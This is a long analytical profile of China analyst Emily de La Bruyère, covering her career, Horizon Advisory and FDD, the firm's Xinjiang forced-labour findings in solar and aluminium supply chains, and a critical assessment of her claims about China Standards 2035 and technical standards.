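# Emily de La Bruyère: career, research on China and advice to the US government

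## Who is Emily de La Bruyère, and what posts does she hold?

Emily de La Bruyère is an American analyst of China's industrial and technology strategy. She and Nathan Picarsic founded Horizon Advisory, a consultancy on China, geopolitics and supply chains. In 2020 both became senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute on national security and foreign policy. She works mainly from Chinese-language company reports, government plans, trade news and academic papers. She uses these to argue that Beijing uses commerce to make other countries depend on Chinese suppliers and networks, and intends to turn that dependence into power.

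De La Bruyère has testified before the Senate Banking Committee, the House Select Committee on China and, three times, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). Congress created the USCC to hold hearings and report each year on the security effects of economic ties with China. The fullest recent summary of her career is the USCC's *Emily de La Bruyère*, a one-page biography for a hearing in February 2025.

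Her influence on Capitol Hill seems to predate her first testimony there, which she gave to the Senate Banking Committee on March 5, 2020, about Chinese makers of railcars and buses. Three months earlier, Congress had restricted the use of federal transit money to buy from two of them, CRRC and BYD. The committee's chairman, Mike Crapo, told the four witnesses that all of them had been "valuable resources to the Committee" while it was getting that language into law, according to the official record, *Threats Posed by State-Owned and State-Supported Enterprises to Public Transportation* (2021). The praise may have been partly courtesy, and Crapo did not say what each witness had contributed, but it puts her among the people the committee's staff consulted in 2019, when she had barely any public profile.

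She has also worked with people well outside FDD's circle. She and Picarsic wrote the Brookings Institution report *China as a 'cyber great power'* (2021) with John Ferguson and Rush Doshi, a China scholar who had joined the Biden administration by the time it was published. The report applies her usual method to a new industry, comparing what Chinese officials and companies tell foreigners about telecommunications with what they tell each other.

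### Education and early career

De La Bruyère earned a bachelor's degree at Princeton University and a master's at Sciences Po, the political-science university in Paris, both summa cum laude. At Sciences Po she was a Michel David-Weill Fellow. Her USCC biographies of 2020, 2023 and 2025 list the degrees in the same way, without her subjects or graduation years.

Her official biographies also don't explain where she learned Chinese, a surprising gap for someone whose reputation rests on reading it. In its undated profile, *Emily de La Bruyère*, FDD credits her with "extensive Chinese language research". Her work is better evidence of her Chinese. In her written statement to the Senate, *Testimony of Emily de La Bruyere* (2020), she said she spent her days "buried in Chinese primary sources", and the footnotes support this.

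De La Bruyère's comparison of two annual reports from CRRC, a state-owned Chinese company and the world's largest maker of rolling stock, shows why it helps to read Chinese. By her count, the Chinese report for 2018 disclosed about 1.37 billion yuan in direct subsidies, while the English report for the same year showed about 243 million yuan in "government grants". She then told the senators that the real figure was "orders of magnitude" higher than the English one. That overstates a good finding, because on her own numbers it was a little under six times higher.

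Her career before Horizon is harder to trace. On an undated author page, *Emily de la Bruyere*, in Providence, a magazine about Christianity and foreign policy, she is described as directing China research at an unnamed firm serving "defense, intelligence, and corporate leaders". That firm may have been the Long Term Strategy Group, a defense consultancy. The group's slides, *Military-Civil Fusion* (2019), are dated May 8, 2019, and were for a symposium on military procurement research at the Naval Postgraduate School. In her Senate testimony, de La Bruyère listed a paper for the same symposium as joint work with Picarsic, along with a follow-up article whose title matches that of the slides. These links suggest that the two probably worked for the group, or at least with it, in the spring of 2019, although neither founder's official biographies mention it.

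Military-civil fusion, the subject of that 2019 work, has remained central to de La Bruyère's research. It is China's policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian and military users. John Dotson, who edited a special issue of the journal China Brief on the policy, called it "a complex set of initiatives" in *Editor's Note for Military-Civil Fusion Issue* (2019), with a core aim of using civilian expertise to build better weapons. The State Department described it more ominously in *What is Military-Civil Fusion (MCF)?*, a public explainer from Mike Pompeo's time as secretary. It said China wants to remove the barriers between its civilian and military sectors so that it can have the most technologically advanced armed forces in the world.

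De La Bruyère puts more emphasis on commerce. In her Senate testimony she described military-civil fusion as a way of hiding strategic positioning behind ordinary business, and gave the example of a private company that makes electric buses. If the policy is about weapons, an investigator looks for laboratories, or for components that end up in weapons. On her reading, a contract for city buses can also matter because it gives the Chinese state a foothold in another country's infrastructure, so many more companies fall under suspicion.

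She also often discusses Made in China 2025, the ten-year manufacturing plan from 2015 that named Beijing's priority industries. She sees it as the first phase of a longer project in which China takes control of the physical components of global industry and then sets the rules for how they work together.

### Horizon Advisory and Nathan Picarsic

The founders' biographies do not give a founding date for Horizon Advisory. The earliest dated document showing de La Bruyère at the firm is the Senate testimony of March 2020, when her title was "principal" and she ran its China analysis. If she and Picarsic did come from the Long Term Strategy Group, Horizon was most likely founded between May 2019 and that hearing. By May 2020 the firm had already published one series of reports on the coronavirus and another on Chinese technical standards, and national newspapers had cited its work.

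Picarsic came to the partnership with a different background, partly in business. He has a bachelor's degree from Harvard and took executive courses at Harvard Business School and at the Defense Acquisition University, where the Pentagon trains its procurement staff. He had followed China's effect on economic and military balances for more than a decade, according to FDD's undated profile, *Nathan Picarsic*. According to Carnegie Mellon University's profile, also titled *Nathan Picarsic*, he has start-up experience, has worked on strategy, accounting and products, and has helped companies write proposals for government research money. He knows how the Defense Department buys things, which is useful to a firm that wants the department as a reader or customer.

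Picarsic is also an investor. *Nathan Picarsic*, a speaker biography from the Solar Energy Events industry conferences, lists him as managing Futura, a fund for early-stage industrial companies, and advising start-ups at Carnegie Mellon's Project Olympus. He may therefore have a financial interest in Horizon's policy advice, because tighter limits on Chinese suppliers would tend to help their competitors, and a fund of this kind might own some of them. This possible interest is not evidence that the research is slanted.

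Horizon's description of itself has changed, as shown by the biographies that witnesses and speakers supply for events. The USCC's first *Emily de La Bruyere*, from 2020, does not describe the firm. The second *Emily de La Bruyere*, for a hearing in March 2023, describes Horizon as a consultancy. Two years later, the firm was described as selling intelligence. Solar Energy Events' *Nate Picarsic*, a conference biography that lists a session in 2026, adds the word "data".

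| Date | Where | Description of Horizon Advisory |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | de La Bruyere, Senate testimony | "a research firm" |
| May 2020 | FDD press release | "a strategy consulting group" |
| April 2021 | Brookings Institution | "a geopolitical consultancy" |
| March 2023 | USCC | "a geopolitical consultancy" |
| February 2025 | USCC | "a leading geopolitical and supply chain intelligence provider" |
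| 2026 | Solar Energy Events | "geopolitical and supply chain risk intelligence and data provider" |

There is a product behind the newer wording, though some of this is marketing and a change of label does not prove a change of business. On its page for *The Chip Risk Monitor*, Horizon Advisory offers a way to score companies in the microelectronics supply chain. Each company gets one rating for its own risk profile and another for "contamination risk", Horizon's term for the danger from the company's network of connections. Clients receive regular threat assessments with policy recommendations.

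A data provider can sell the same ratings to every importer that has to know who its suppliers' suppliers are, whereas a consultancy sells advice to one client at a time. Demand for those ratings grows when Washington tightens the rules. On the same page, the founders write that as long as companies fail to fix the weak points in their supply chains, "industry is sabotaging American security". They may well believe this and may well be right, but they also sell data for fixing those weak points, so their public warnings serve their commercial interest.

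### The Foundation for Defense of Democracies

FDD announced both appointments on May 19, 2020, in a press release, *China Experts Emily de La Bruyére And Nate Picarsic Join Foundation …* (2020). Its chief executive, Mark Dubowitz, praised the pair's "groundbreaking ability to mine Chinese-language sources" and linked it to FDD's work with American policymakers and allies. The appointments gave FDD, which was expanding its research on China, two people who could supply new material, and gave the founders of a very young firm an established platform in Washington. The pair said in their own statement that FDD was "uniquely positioned to drive action".

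FDD said in the announcement that the two would contribute to the China work of three of its centers, which deal with economic and financial power, military and political power, and cyber and technology. It did not specify their duties, hours or pay. A senior fellow there writes, speaks at events and briefs officials under FDD's name, and can have another main job. De La Bruyère had already appeared at an FDD event on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of building infrastructure abroad, and she continued to run Horizon after the appointment. FDD also reposts work that its fellows do elsewhere, as it did with the Brookings report.

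FDD calls itself non-partisan and says it takes no money from any government. Its founder and president, Cliff May, repeated this in May 2026 at an event on Chinese components in the American power grid, *The Electrotech Stack at Risk* (2026), saying "Never have, never will." He did not say which private donors fund it.

An institute can also be non-partisan without being neutral. In the 2020 announcement, Jonathan Schanzer, then FDD's senior vice president for research, said that the two would add to its efforts in "exposing and challenging" the Chinese Communist Party's illicit activities. An institute with that mission hires people who share its basic view of the Party. Their findings may still be sound, but FDD's praise is not an independent check on them.

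### Present posts, and who vouches for them

In February 2025 de La Bruyère worked full-time at Horizon and held three fellowships alongside that job. She was a senior fellow at FDD, a senior visiting fellow at the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy at Purdue University in Indiana, and a non-resident fellow at the National Bureau of Asian Research, a research institute. "Non-resident" means that she does not work on the institute's premises.

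That biography is the latest dated list of her posts, so it is uncertain whether she still holds all of them in December 2026. FDD's profile of her and the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy's *Emily de La Bruyère* both list her as a current fellow, but neither is dated. The 2026 conference biography still lists Picarsic at FDD and the Krach Institute. The two joined FDD together, which makes it somewhat more likely that she has stayed there too. There is no firmer evidence for her own posts after February 2025.

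Almost everything public about her background comes from her or from organizations she works with, as the wording shows. FDD's press release, its profile of her, the Krach Institute's page and an undated page at the Hertog Foundation, an educational charity, all credit her with having "pioneered novel data collection and analysis tools". The four texts are nearly identical, so they count as one source. Three of them also describe her work as the first in the West to document China Standards 2035, a Chinese planning effort on technical standards, and the press release credits her and Picarsic jointly.

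Details in her biographies can change as the text is reused. FDD's 2020 press release said that newspapers and websites including the New York Times, the Washington Post and CNBC had cited the pair's analyses. FDD's profile of her gives nearly the same list as places where her own commentary "has appeared", which implies that they published her rather than cited her. The 2025 USCC biography separates her own writing from coverage of her work. It says that her commentaries have run in outlets "ranging from Bloomberg to TechCrunch", and that the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, The Economist and the Washington Post have profiled her work on supply chains.

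The basic facts are still credible. Her biographies submitted to a federal commission over the years list the same degrees, and a false degree would be easy to expose. The Senate's hearing record independently confirms her testimony and her position at Horizon in March 2020. The larger claims, about pioneering tools and being first, have weaker support because only she and her colleagues vouch for them.

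## What has Horizon Advisory found about Chinese supply chains?

Horizon Advisory reported in January 2021 that major Chinese solar companies showed signs of using forced labor from Xinjiang. In April 2022 it found similar signs at the region's eight main aluminum producers. Some of the companies it named replied, and other researchers searched the same kinds of records. Later research mostly supports both reports, though the case against one of the solar companies, Daqo, looks weaker than the rest.

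Xinjiang, in northwestern China, is home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. Chinese authorities detained an estimated one million people there at the height of a crackdown that began in 2017, according to Human Rights Watch's *Asleep at the Wheel* (2024). The authorities also run "labor transfers", in which officials go door to door in rural areas and move people into factory jobs. Beijing calls this poverty relief and says the work is voluntary.

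### How the firm builds a case

Horizon's researchers search public Chinese-language records, including local government notices and news, for a company's ties to a state program, then look for the company's customers abroad.

For example, Horizon found filings showing that the Xinjiang smelter of Xinfa Group, an aluminum company, grew out of a 2009 agreement with the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps (XPCC), a state-run paramilitary conglomerate. The US Treasury sanctioned the XPCC in 2020 over human-rights abuses. Horizon also found a record of the smelter seeking 400 workers in 2020 from a town's "employment transfer guidance station". Xinfa said on its website that its wheel-making unit supplied truck, car and bus manufacturers with sales networks in the United States, Japan, South Korea and Canada. Stringer (2022) reported these findings for Bloomberg in *BMW, Volkswagen suppliers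 face scrutiny over ties to Xinjiang*.

Records like these are good evidence that a company joined a program, partly because companies and local officials were proud of it and published headcounts and photographs. They can't show whether a particular worker was free to refuse or how managers treated workers once they arrived. They also don't show that metal from Xinfa's Xinjiang smelter went into any particular wheel.

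Those gaps are very hard to fill on the ground. When two Bloomberg reporters flew to Xinjiang in March 2021 to see the polysilicon plants, police boarded their plane. Agents then followed them for three days, blocked their attempts to talk to locals and deleted their photographs (Murtaugh, Murphy and colleagues, 2021, *Secrecy and Abuse Claims Haunt China's Solar Factories in Xinjiang*). The trade-finance magazine GTR reported in *Warnings sounded over Xinjiang-made aluminium in global supply chains* that the United Steelworkers union had told the US government that audit firms had stopped inspecting labor practices in the region after threats to their staff. A company's assurance that it audits its suppliers therefore means little for plants in Xinjiang.

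Much depends on whether a company's joining a program implies forced labor. The International Labour Organization's convention defines forced labor as work done "under the menace of penalty". Rune Steenberg, a Xinjiang specialist in Berlin, told Bloomberg that people who refuse a transfer risk repercussions for themselves and their families. Kevin He of Daqo New Energy, one of the solar companies, replied to other researchers that joining a program proves nothing and that accusers need clear evidence of a violation at the company concerned. Steenberg's argument seems stronger for the program as a whole, since someone who could be detained for refusing isn't choosing freely. But Kevin He has a point about individual companies, because taking transferred workers is strong grounds for suspicion but doesn't by itself establish forced labor.

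### The solar report

The New York Times first reported Horizon Advisory's findings on January 8, 2021, under the headline "Chinese Solar Companies Tied to Use of Forced Labor", according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China* (2021). Horizon named GCL-Poly, East Hope Group, Daqo New Energy, Xinte Energy and Jinko Solar. The first four make polysilicon, the refined silicon in most solar panels, and their Xinjiang plants produced nearly half the world's supply. Jinko was the world's largest panel maker.

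The main indicator was that a company had accepted workers the government had moved from poor parts of Xinjiang. Horizon also counted help with "re-education" programs, which it said "impose political and military training" on ethnic minorities. Horizon then traced the polysilicon to its buyers. Greentech Media reported that Daqo had public contracts with the panel makers JA Solar and Trina Solar, which had supplied projects in Vietnam and Spain. It also reported that GCL-Poly had formed a joint venture with Canadian Solar, whose subsidiary built solar projects in the United States.

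De La Bruyère went further in public than this evidence allowed. Horizon had written of "indicators of forced labor". In a comment published by the Alliance for American Manufacturing, a trade group, she said that as long as Americans built their solar industry on Chinese sources, "we are building on a foundation of forced labor". She reasoned that the Chinese industry is so vertically integrated that forced labor at the polysilicon stage implicates everything made from it. That is a fair argument about risk, but it doesn't establish whether a given panel contains material made with forced labor.

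Jinko denied the allegations. In a letter to customers, Nigel Cockroft, a general manager at the company, called the report "false and misleading" and said Jinko had worked to move supply for the US market out of Xinjiang. Moving that supply reduced the risk for American buyers but did not show who worked in Jinko's Xinjiang plant.

Daqo replied more specifically that only 18 of the 1,934 workers at its Xinjiang subsidiary belonged to ethnic minorities and none were Uyghur, according to a Global Times report cited in *China's Solar Dominance Presents Biden With an Ugly Dilemma* (Swanson and Plumer, 2021). Zhang Longgen, the subsidiary's vice chairman, said that polysilicon plants were not labor-intensive and that employees could quit if they wanted. The Global Times belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, and outsiders could not check its numbers. If the figures are right, large-scale transfers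 of Uyghurs to Daqo's own plant are unlikely.

Other researchers found evidence against three of the other companies. GCL-Poly had said in a 2019 report that it took 121 poor minority workers from southern Xinjiang. Adrian Zenz, a German researcher who studies the labor program, found local-government photographs from 2017 of workers about to leave for companies including East Hope. He also found a 2018 government statement that Xinte's parent company, TBEA, was accepting up to 300 poor workers from Hotan, a largely Uyghur area. Murtaugh and colleagues wrote that Horizon's findings "dovetail" with many of Zenz's documents and with an October 2020 report by S&P Global Market Intelligence, so Horizon was not the first to raise the problem. Horizon, Zenz and S&P all used public records. Their agreement suggests that Horizon read the records correctly, but it adds no evidence from inside the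 plants.

The same Bloomberg article described Daqo as the one Xinjiang producer that researchers had not linked to the transfer program, although Horizon had linked it three months earlier. This suggests that the reporters either overlooked Horizon's evidence on Daqo or did not find it persuasive.

Laura Murphy of Sheffield Hallam University and the supply-chain analyst Nyrola Elimä published the most thorough independent study, *In Broad Daylight*, in May 2021. They identified 11 companies engaged in labor transfers and 90 Chinese and international companies whose supply chains were affected. They also traced the supply chain past polysilicon to Hoshine, the world's largest maker of the cruder silicon used to make it. According to CNN's *Solar panels are key to Biden's energy plan*, Daqo bought about a third of its raw material from Hoshine, where the government placed "surplus" rural workers.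 Murphy and Elimä argued that this tainted Daqo's product whatever happened in its own plant. This is a better argument against Daqo than the claim that it took transferred workers itself, because Daqo can't rebut it by citing its headcount.

### The aluminum study

Horizon published its aluminum study on April 8, 2022, the day Picarsic was due to testify to the Forced Labor Enforcement Task Force, the US body then working out how to apply a new ban on goods from Xinjiang. The eight producers in the study made about 17% of China's aluminum, and Xinjiang as a whole made about 9% of the world's. The law firm Crowell & Moring summarized which indicators Horizon had found at each company:

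| Producer | Took part in labor transfers | Subordinate to XPCC | "Ethnic policy" leader | Coordinated transfer subprograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang Sixth Division (Xinfa) | Yes | Yes | | |
| East Hope Nonferrous Metals | Yes | | | Yes |
| Tianshan | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| Qiya | Yes | | | Yes |
| Jiarun | Yes | | Yes | |
| Shenhuo | Yes | | | |
| Tianlong | Yes | | Yes | |
| Zhonghe | | Yes | | Yes |

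Horizon was more careful this time, writing that the findings were "not intended to be conclusive". De La Bruyère told Bloomberg that documents alone could not prove involvement in forced labor, though she had seen more signs of complicity than in any earlier case. Some readers immediately repeated the findings without the caveat. In *The U.S. Has a "Moral Responsibility"*, Brotherton-Bunch (2022) told the Alliance for American Manufacturing's readers that, according to the researchers, all eight companies "use forced labor".

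Aluminum is even harder to trace than polysilicon. Smelters in Xinjiang use cheap coal power to make the metal from alumina, a powder refined from bauxite ore, which they bring in from other parts of China. The region has little capacity to make alloys or finished parts, so most of the metal leaves as plain ingots. Factories elsewhere in China melt these down and mix them with other metal, so nobody can tell how much came from Xinjiang. Traders make the metal's origin even harder to trace. Glencore, a commodities company, told Human Rights Watch that it bought from the Tianshan smelter and sold the metal to customers inside China.

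The aluminum can end up in products such as cars, aircraft, appliances and drink cans. Horizon concentrated on cars. Zhonghe's customers included a Beijing parts maker that supplied BMW, BYD, Nio and Volkswagen's Chinese venture. Volkswagen said it had no evidence of forced labor at its Xinjiang suppliers and knew of no aluminum from the region in its products. BMW pointed to its suppliers' contracts and BYD to its labor audits. Volkswagen later told Human Rights Watch that it still had "blind spots" about where its aluminum came from.

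Human Rights Watch carried out the best test of the study in 2023, when it reviewed the sources behind Horizon's report and a separate one by Sheffield Hallam and NomoGaia, a nongovernmental organization, along with further company and government statements. It found "credible evidence" that Xinjiang's aluminum producers were taking part in labor transfers, including transfers to East Hope in 2017, 2018 and 2020. It also found that Zhonghe, the only producer without a "yes" in the first column above, co-owned a coal company that took part in transfers in 2019 and 2023. Like Horizon's researchers, Human Rights Watch could not do fieldwork, so its findings also confirm that companies took part in transfers but not what conditions workers faced.

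### What US law did about solar and aluminum

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act became law in December 2021 and took effect in June 2022. It requires US customs officials to presume that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang involves forced labor unless the importer proves otherwise. The same presumption applies to goods from companies on the act's Entity List, wherever in China they are made. Polysilicon was an enforcement priority from the start.

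Horizon's solar report may have helped build support for treating polysilicon this way, but it wasn't the reason for the act. The House had passed a version in 2020, before the report came out. The main US solar trade group, the Solar Energy Industries Association (SEIA), had also been telling its members for months to leave Xinjiang.

Horizon has a somewhat better claim to have influenced policy on aluminum, though it was probably one influence among several. In the spring of 2022, Picarsic suggested that aluminum could join the priority list within six months, but it took more than two years. In the meantime, customs officers detained only a limited number of aluminum products, and when Crowell & Moring wrote its summary, only one of the eight producers, East Hope, was on the Entity List. Human Rights Watch's report, which had started partly from Horizon's sources, contributed to a Senate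 inquiry in May 2024, and the government added aluminum to the priority list that summer.

The law's effect on trade routes is clearer than its effect on Xinjiang. *Over-Exposed* (Crawford and Murphy, 2023) re-examined the solar industry and rated the five largest manufacturers as having "high" or "very high" potential exposure to the region, even though several had opened plants elsewhere for Western markets. More recently, the Uyghur Human Rights Project found that enforcement was shifting the risk of forced labor between countries rather than ending it, according to the China Global South Project's *Uyghur Forced Labor May Be Distributed Across Global South Supply Chains* (2026).

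### Later reports, and who pays for them

Horizon returned to solar in September 2024 with *Sunburn*, this time focusing on industrial power. Horizon argued that Chinese companies were building panel-assembly plants in the United States to collect tax credits while keeping the more valuable production stages in China. The credit was worth 7 cents a watt, or up to $350 million a year for a five-gigawatt factory, according to Energy Connects' *China’s US Solar Outposts Undermine Homegrown Firms, Report Says*. Horizon also accused SEIA of serving Chinese manufacturers' interests, citing its lobbying for a pause in solar tariffs and the Chinese-owned companies represented on its board.

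Horizon Advisory's largest recent study is *Microsoft in China*, which is undated but seems to have appeared around the end of 2025. It argues that three decades of business and research in China have made Microsoft a risk to the US government, which depends heavily on its software. Much of the most alarming material comes from the news organization ProPublica, which revealed in July 2025 that engineers in China had been helping to maintain Pentagon cloud systems. Horizon's summary carelessly calls these engineers "digital escorts". The escorts were the Americans with security clearances who relayed the engineers' work, as a later passage in the report makes fairly clear.

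Horizon's own contribution is mostly archival research. It used Chinese records to trace Microsoft's support for the Lotus Hill Institute, a computer-vision center that the head of Microsoft's Asian research lab co-founded in 2004, and to follow former Microsoft researchers into Chinese state talent programs. As with the factories, the records show an affiliation but not how much harm followed. For instance, Horizon writes that Microsoft's sharing of source code with a Chinese security agency since 2003 "likely" gave Beijing deep insight into its software, which is plausible but an inference.

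The firm calls itself independent. It says in the same report that its clients include "businesses, investors, and governments", but names none of them. Neither the opening pages nor the conclusion of *Microsoft in China* names a sponsor, nor does the summary of *Sunburn* published by the Coalition for a Prosperous America, a US manufacturers' group. That coalition and the Alliance for American Manufacturing have both promoted Horizon's work, and their members stand to gain from limits on Chinese goods, but there is no public evidence that either group paid for any of that work. The first recommendation in *Microsoft in China* is that the government buy from more of Microsoft's competitors, and a reader can't tell whether any of those competitors is a client.

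## What does she argue about China's technology standards?

De La Bruyère argues that Beijing wants to write the technical rules for new networks such as 5G, and that these rules will give it power over the companies and governments that depend on the networks. In 2020 she and Picarsic brought wide attention to China Standards 2035, a Chinese research and planning effort that had mostly interested specialists. Chinese documents support her view of how much Beijing cares about standards, but there is much less evidence that it can use them to dominate companies or governments.

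### How companies gain from standards

A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products from different makers work together. Because shipping containers have standard dimensions, ports around the world can lift and stack them. Engineers and researchers, many of them from companies, write standards in committees, debating proposals until they agree or vote. This often takes eighteen months to three years, Sheehan and Feldgoise write in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (2023). The best-known committees belong to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency.

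The detailed specifications for 5G come from another body, the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP). Its members had to decide how to protect signals between a phone and a mast from errors. ORCA, an Indian research institute, notes that they chose polar codes, the method Huawei favored, for the channels that carry control signals. They chose a rival method that Qualcomm had backed for the bulk of the data.

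A company that makes standard 5G equipment has to use both methods, and it may owe royalties to whoever holds the patents. The patent holder also gets a head start because its engineers already know how to build the technology. China had long paid such royalties, and its failure to propose competitive mobile standards cost it tens of billions of dollars in them, according to Seaman (2020) in *China and the New Geopolitics of Technical Standardization*. He quotes a popular Chinese saying that third-tier companies make products, second-tier companies make technology and first-tier companies make standards.

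### Platform geopolitics

De La Bruyère and Picarsic think that much more than royalties is at stake. They use the term "platform geopolitics" for competition between states to control the systems through which people exchange goods, money and information. The fullest account of the idea is *The New Metrics for Building Geopolitical Power in a New World*, an essay published in The National Interest in spring 2020. It is very likely de La Bruyère's work. Its phrase "new-type" power, for example, closely resembles "A New Type of Geopolitical Power", the title of her chapter in the report *China's Digital Ambitions* (de La Bruyère, Hoffman and Sutter, 2022).

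She starts from the claim that exchange now matters more than stocks of weapons or capital. Exchange needs networks, such as telecoms systems and financial markets; standards, the rules that govern those networks; and platforms where people do business, such as WeChat or the New York Stock Exchange. Beijing tries to shape the standards while subsidized Chinese companies build the networks. Other countries join because the biggest network is the most useful, and leaving gets harder as more of them join. Whoever is in control can then take a cut of transactions, favor its own companies, collect data and threaten to cut off an opponent.

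The essay compares this with Amazon. A seller with a better chair still has to go through Amazon, which can see how well the chair sells and bring out a cheaper copy. If China held that position toward whole countries, American strength in innovation would count for less, because the inventions would pass through a network that China controlled. (The essay also says that Amazon "is not profitable", which was wrong: it earned more than $11 billion in 2019.)

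The comparison explains dependence well, but a standard usually has no owner who can cut off its users the way Amazon can remove a seller. Huawei can't shut down a foreign network just because the network uses its patented methods. Access to data and the power to coerce come mostly from running a network or supplying and maintaining its equipment. The essay obscures this distinction by counting currencies and World Trade Organization regulations as standards alongside 5G. Her case is therefore strongest where a Chinese company both shapes the standard and builds the network.

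She has better evidence about what Beijing intends than about what it has achieved. In the 2021 Brookings Institution report, she and her co-authors found that Chinese officials and companies talk to foreigners about openness and free markets but speak differently at home. The phrase "cyber great power" has appeared in the title of almost every major speech on telecommunications that Xi Jinping has given to a domestic audience since 2014, but it rarely appears in messages meant for foreigners. That difference is hard to explain as careless translation.

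### Was Horizon first to China Standards 2035?

Horizon Advisory published its main report on the project, *China Standards 2035: Beijing's Platform Geopolitics and "Standardization Work in 2020"*, in April 2020. "Standardization Work in 2020" refers to a work plan that China's standards authorities had issued that March. The plan proposed a national strategy based on two years of government-led research, according to a University of Tokyo essay by Wei (2022). As in its work on supply chains, Horizon took a public Chinese document and explained to Americans why it mattered.

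De La Bruyère told CNBC that the leaders in new technologies were "yet to be determined" and that "power in the world is up for grabs", a phrase CNBC used in the story's headline (Kharpal (2020), *Power is 'up for grabs'*).

Her biography at the Hinrich Foundation, which publishes research on trade, calls her work "the first Western analysis to document" China Standards 2035. That is wrong as worded. SESEC (2018), the European standards bodies' office in China, was already reporting on the project in the project's first months. *CAE Commences Research on China Standards 2035*, a notice from the American technology-industry office USITO, recorded that the research began on March 1, 2018. *China's standard power and its geopolitical implications for Europe*, a Swedish policy paper by Fägersten and Rühlig (2019), also mentioned the project briefly.

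Those mentions were short, but SESEC published a fuller description in December 2019. The project had four research tasks and a six-part draft outline, and more than 300 experts had contributed. SESEC then advertised a public webinar on it for February 2020. Seaman, a researcher at the French institute Ifri, also gave the project its own section in his January 2020 paper. Europeans had therefore documented the project before Horizon did, though Horizon can fairly claim to have helped make it famous and may have written the first long Western study devoted to it.

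The European accounts do support de La Bruyère on one important point, military-civil fusion, which she and Picarsic had been writing about since 2019. One of the four tasks was to bring military and civilian standards together, which Seaman called worrying. Common standards would make fusion easier because the army could use commercial equipment with less adaptation.

### The case against alarm

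In *China Standards 2035 and the Plan for World Domination*, Naomi Wilson told policymakers not to "believe China's own hype". Wilson was then a policy director at the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for technology companies, and Beijing had not yet published a strategy. In her view the plan was partly "chest-puffing propaganda" for a Chinese audience. Beijing paid companies for the number of proposals they made, so a large number of Chinese proposals did not mean that many were good. Experts could reject the weak ones, and companies could ignore any standard they didn't like.

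Wilson's employer represents companies that want open markets, so she isn't neutral either. But Fägersten and Rühlig had no such interest, and they also found that committees rejected most Chinese proposals for new work very early. Some proposals did not make clear what problem the new standard would solve.

Wilson's point about choice is weaker. Fägersten and Rühlig wrote that standards carry "enormous force" even when voluntary on paper, because exporters often have to meet them to sell in a market. A company can ignore a bad standard that nobody uses, but it can't easily ignore one as widely used as 5G. So the voluntary system protects against a clumsy takeover, but less so against a Chinese company that wins with a good design and then collects the rewards.

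There are also documented cases of cheating. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Chinese participants in two telecoms meetings had been ordered to vote for Huawei's proposal. To find out how common this was, Sheehan and Feldgoise read 15 submissions that American private-sector organizations, mostly industry associations, had made to a US government inquiry. Only one described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two more said that the concern existed. The two researchers acknowledge that some organizations may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation in China. Even so, the submissions contain little evidence that a Chinese campaign is capturing the system. LeidenAsiaCentre's *China's Role in Digital Standards for Emerging Technologies* (2021) similarly found that people had often asserted the risks without demonstrating them.

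In *China's quest to shape the world through standards setting* (2021), a summary of her research, de La Bruyère also argued that China can spread its standards outside the committees, through trade agreements and the Belt and Road Initiative. A country that buys a railway built to Chinese standards may have to go back to Chinese companies for repairs. ORCA gives the lines from Djibouti to Addis Ababa and from Abuja to Kaduna as examples, and counts 108 Chinese agreements on standards with 65 countries and institutions. Sheehan and Feldgoise accept that the railway problem is real but found only a handful of cases, and Chinese standards experts told them that many of the agreements had "no substance".

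### What Beijing adopted in 2021

China Standards 2035 never became a plan in its own right. KAN, a German body that works on occupational safety and standards, reported in 2021 that the researchers had published no official final report and that the government had approved no program based on one. Horizon treated the project as more than research, and so did the Global Times, whose *Chinese standards going global an unavoidable trend* (2020) called it "an industrial plan."

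Other ministries and local standards offices fiercely resisted the recommendations because they thought they would lose the power to set standards. Sheehan, Blumenthal and Nelson (2021), in *Three Takeaways From China's New Standards Strategy*, describe this fight and call the work "a multiyear research project". The Party's Central Committee and the State Council finally issued the strategy in October 2021, under a different name and with a 14-year horizon.

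The *National Standardization Development Outline* (2021), translated into English by CSET, gives the main targets. By 2025, the market was to play as large a part as the government in producing standards, and the average time to write a national standard was to fall below 18 months. China would also set up more than 50 "innovation bases" for standards and adopt more than 85 percent of international standards. By 2035, the system would be "market-driven and government-guided".

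The larger role for companies is the biggest difference from the picture of a state that directs everything. Sheehan and colleagues took that role seriously because no government has enough engineers to write all the standards a modern economy needs. They thought the Party was keeping control, and they expected companies to make the state's own system more capable, which is compatible with de La Bruyère's view.

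The 85 percent target leaves room for old-fashioned protectionism, even though it means adopting rules that foreigners helped to write. Sheehan and Feldgoise write that China can push one of its own standards through the ITU, where procedures are weak, and then require foreign companies in China to follow the "international" standard. This works without any power over networks abroad.

The strategy also left out the researchers' suggestion of a new international standards body, dominated by China, for Belt and Road countries. This idea was the closest to de La Bruyère's fears. DGAP, a German foreign-policy institute, noted the omission but warned that Beijing might still return to the idea.

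### Chinese influence now

China's position is strongest in mobile networks. According to ORCA's figures, from an article written after April 2025, Chinese participants account for 33.2 percent of the contributions that 3GPP adopts, just behind the European Union's 36.8 percent. Wilson's point about quantity isn't enough to dismiss these figures, because they count only adopted contributions, but about two-thirds of those still come from participants outside China.

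Sources disagree about China's share of leadership posts in international standards bodies. ORCA says that by 2020 China held more leadership positions at ISO and the IEC than Germany or the United States, but it gives no totals. Sheehan and Feldgoise counted 69 committee secretariats for China at ISO in 2021, which put it sixth, behind both countries. The two claims may refer to different posts, but the second is easier to check.

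At the ITU, the number of Chinese members grew from 22 in 2017 to 106 in 2022. DFRLab's *China's bid to rewrite the internet's DNA* (2025) says that Chinese officials "now hold top leadership posts" there, but that was out of date for the highest post, which passed from Zhao Houlin of China to the American Doreen Bogdan-Martin in January 2023. The same article acknowledges that the Chinese proposal it warns about had still not passed. Many companies have stopped following ITU standards, partly because of low-quality Chinese proposals, so influence there matters less than influence in 3GPP.

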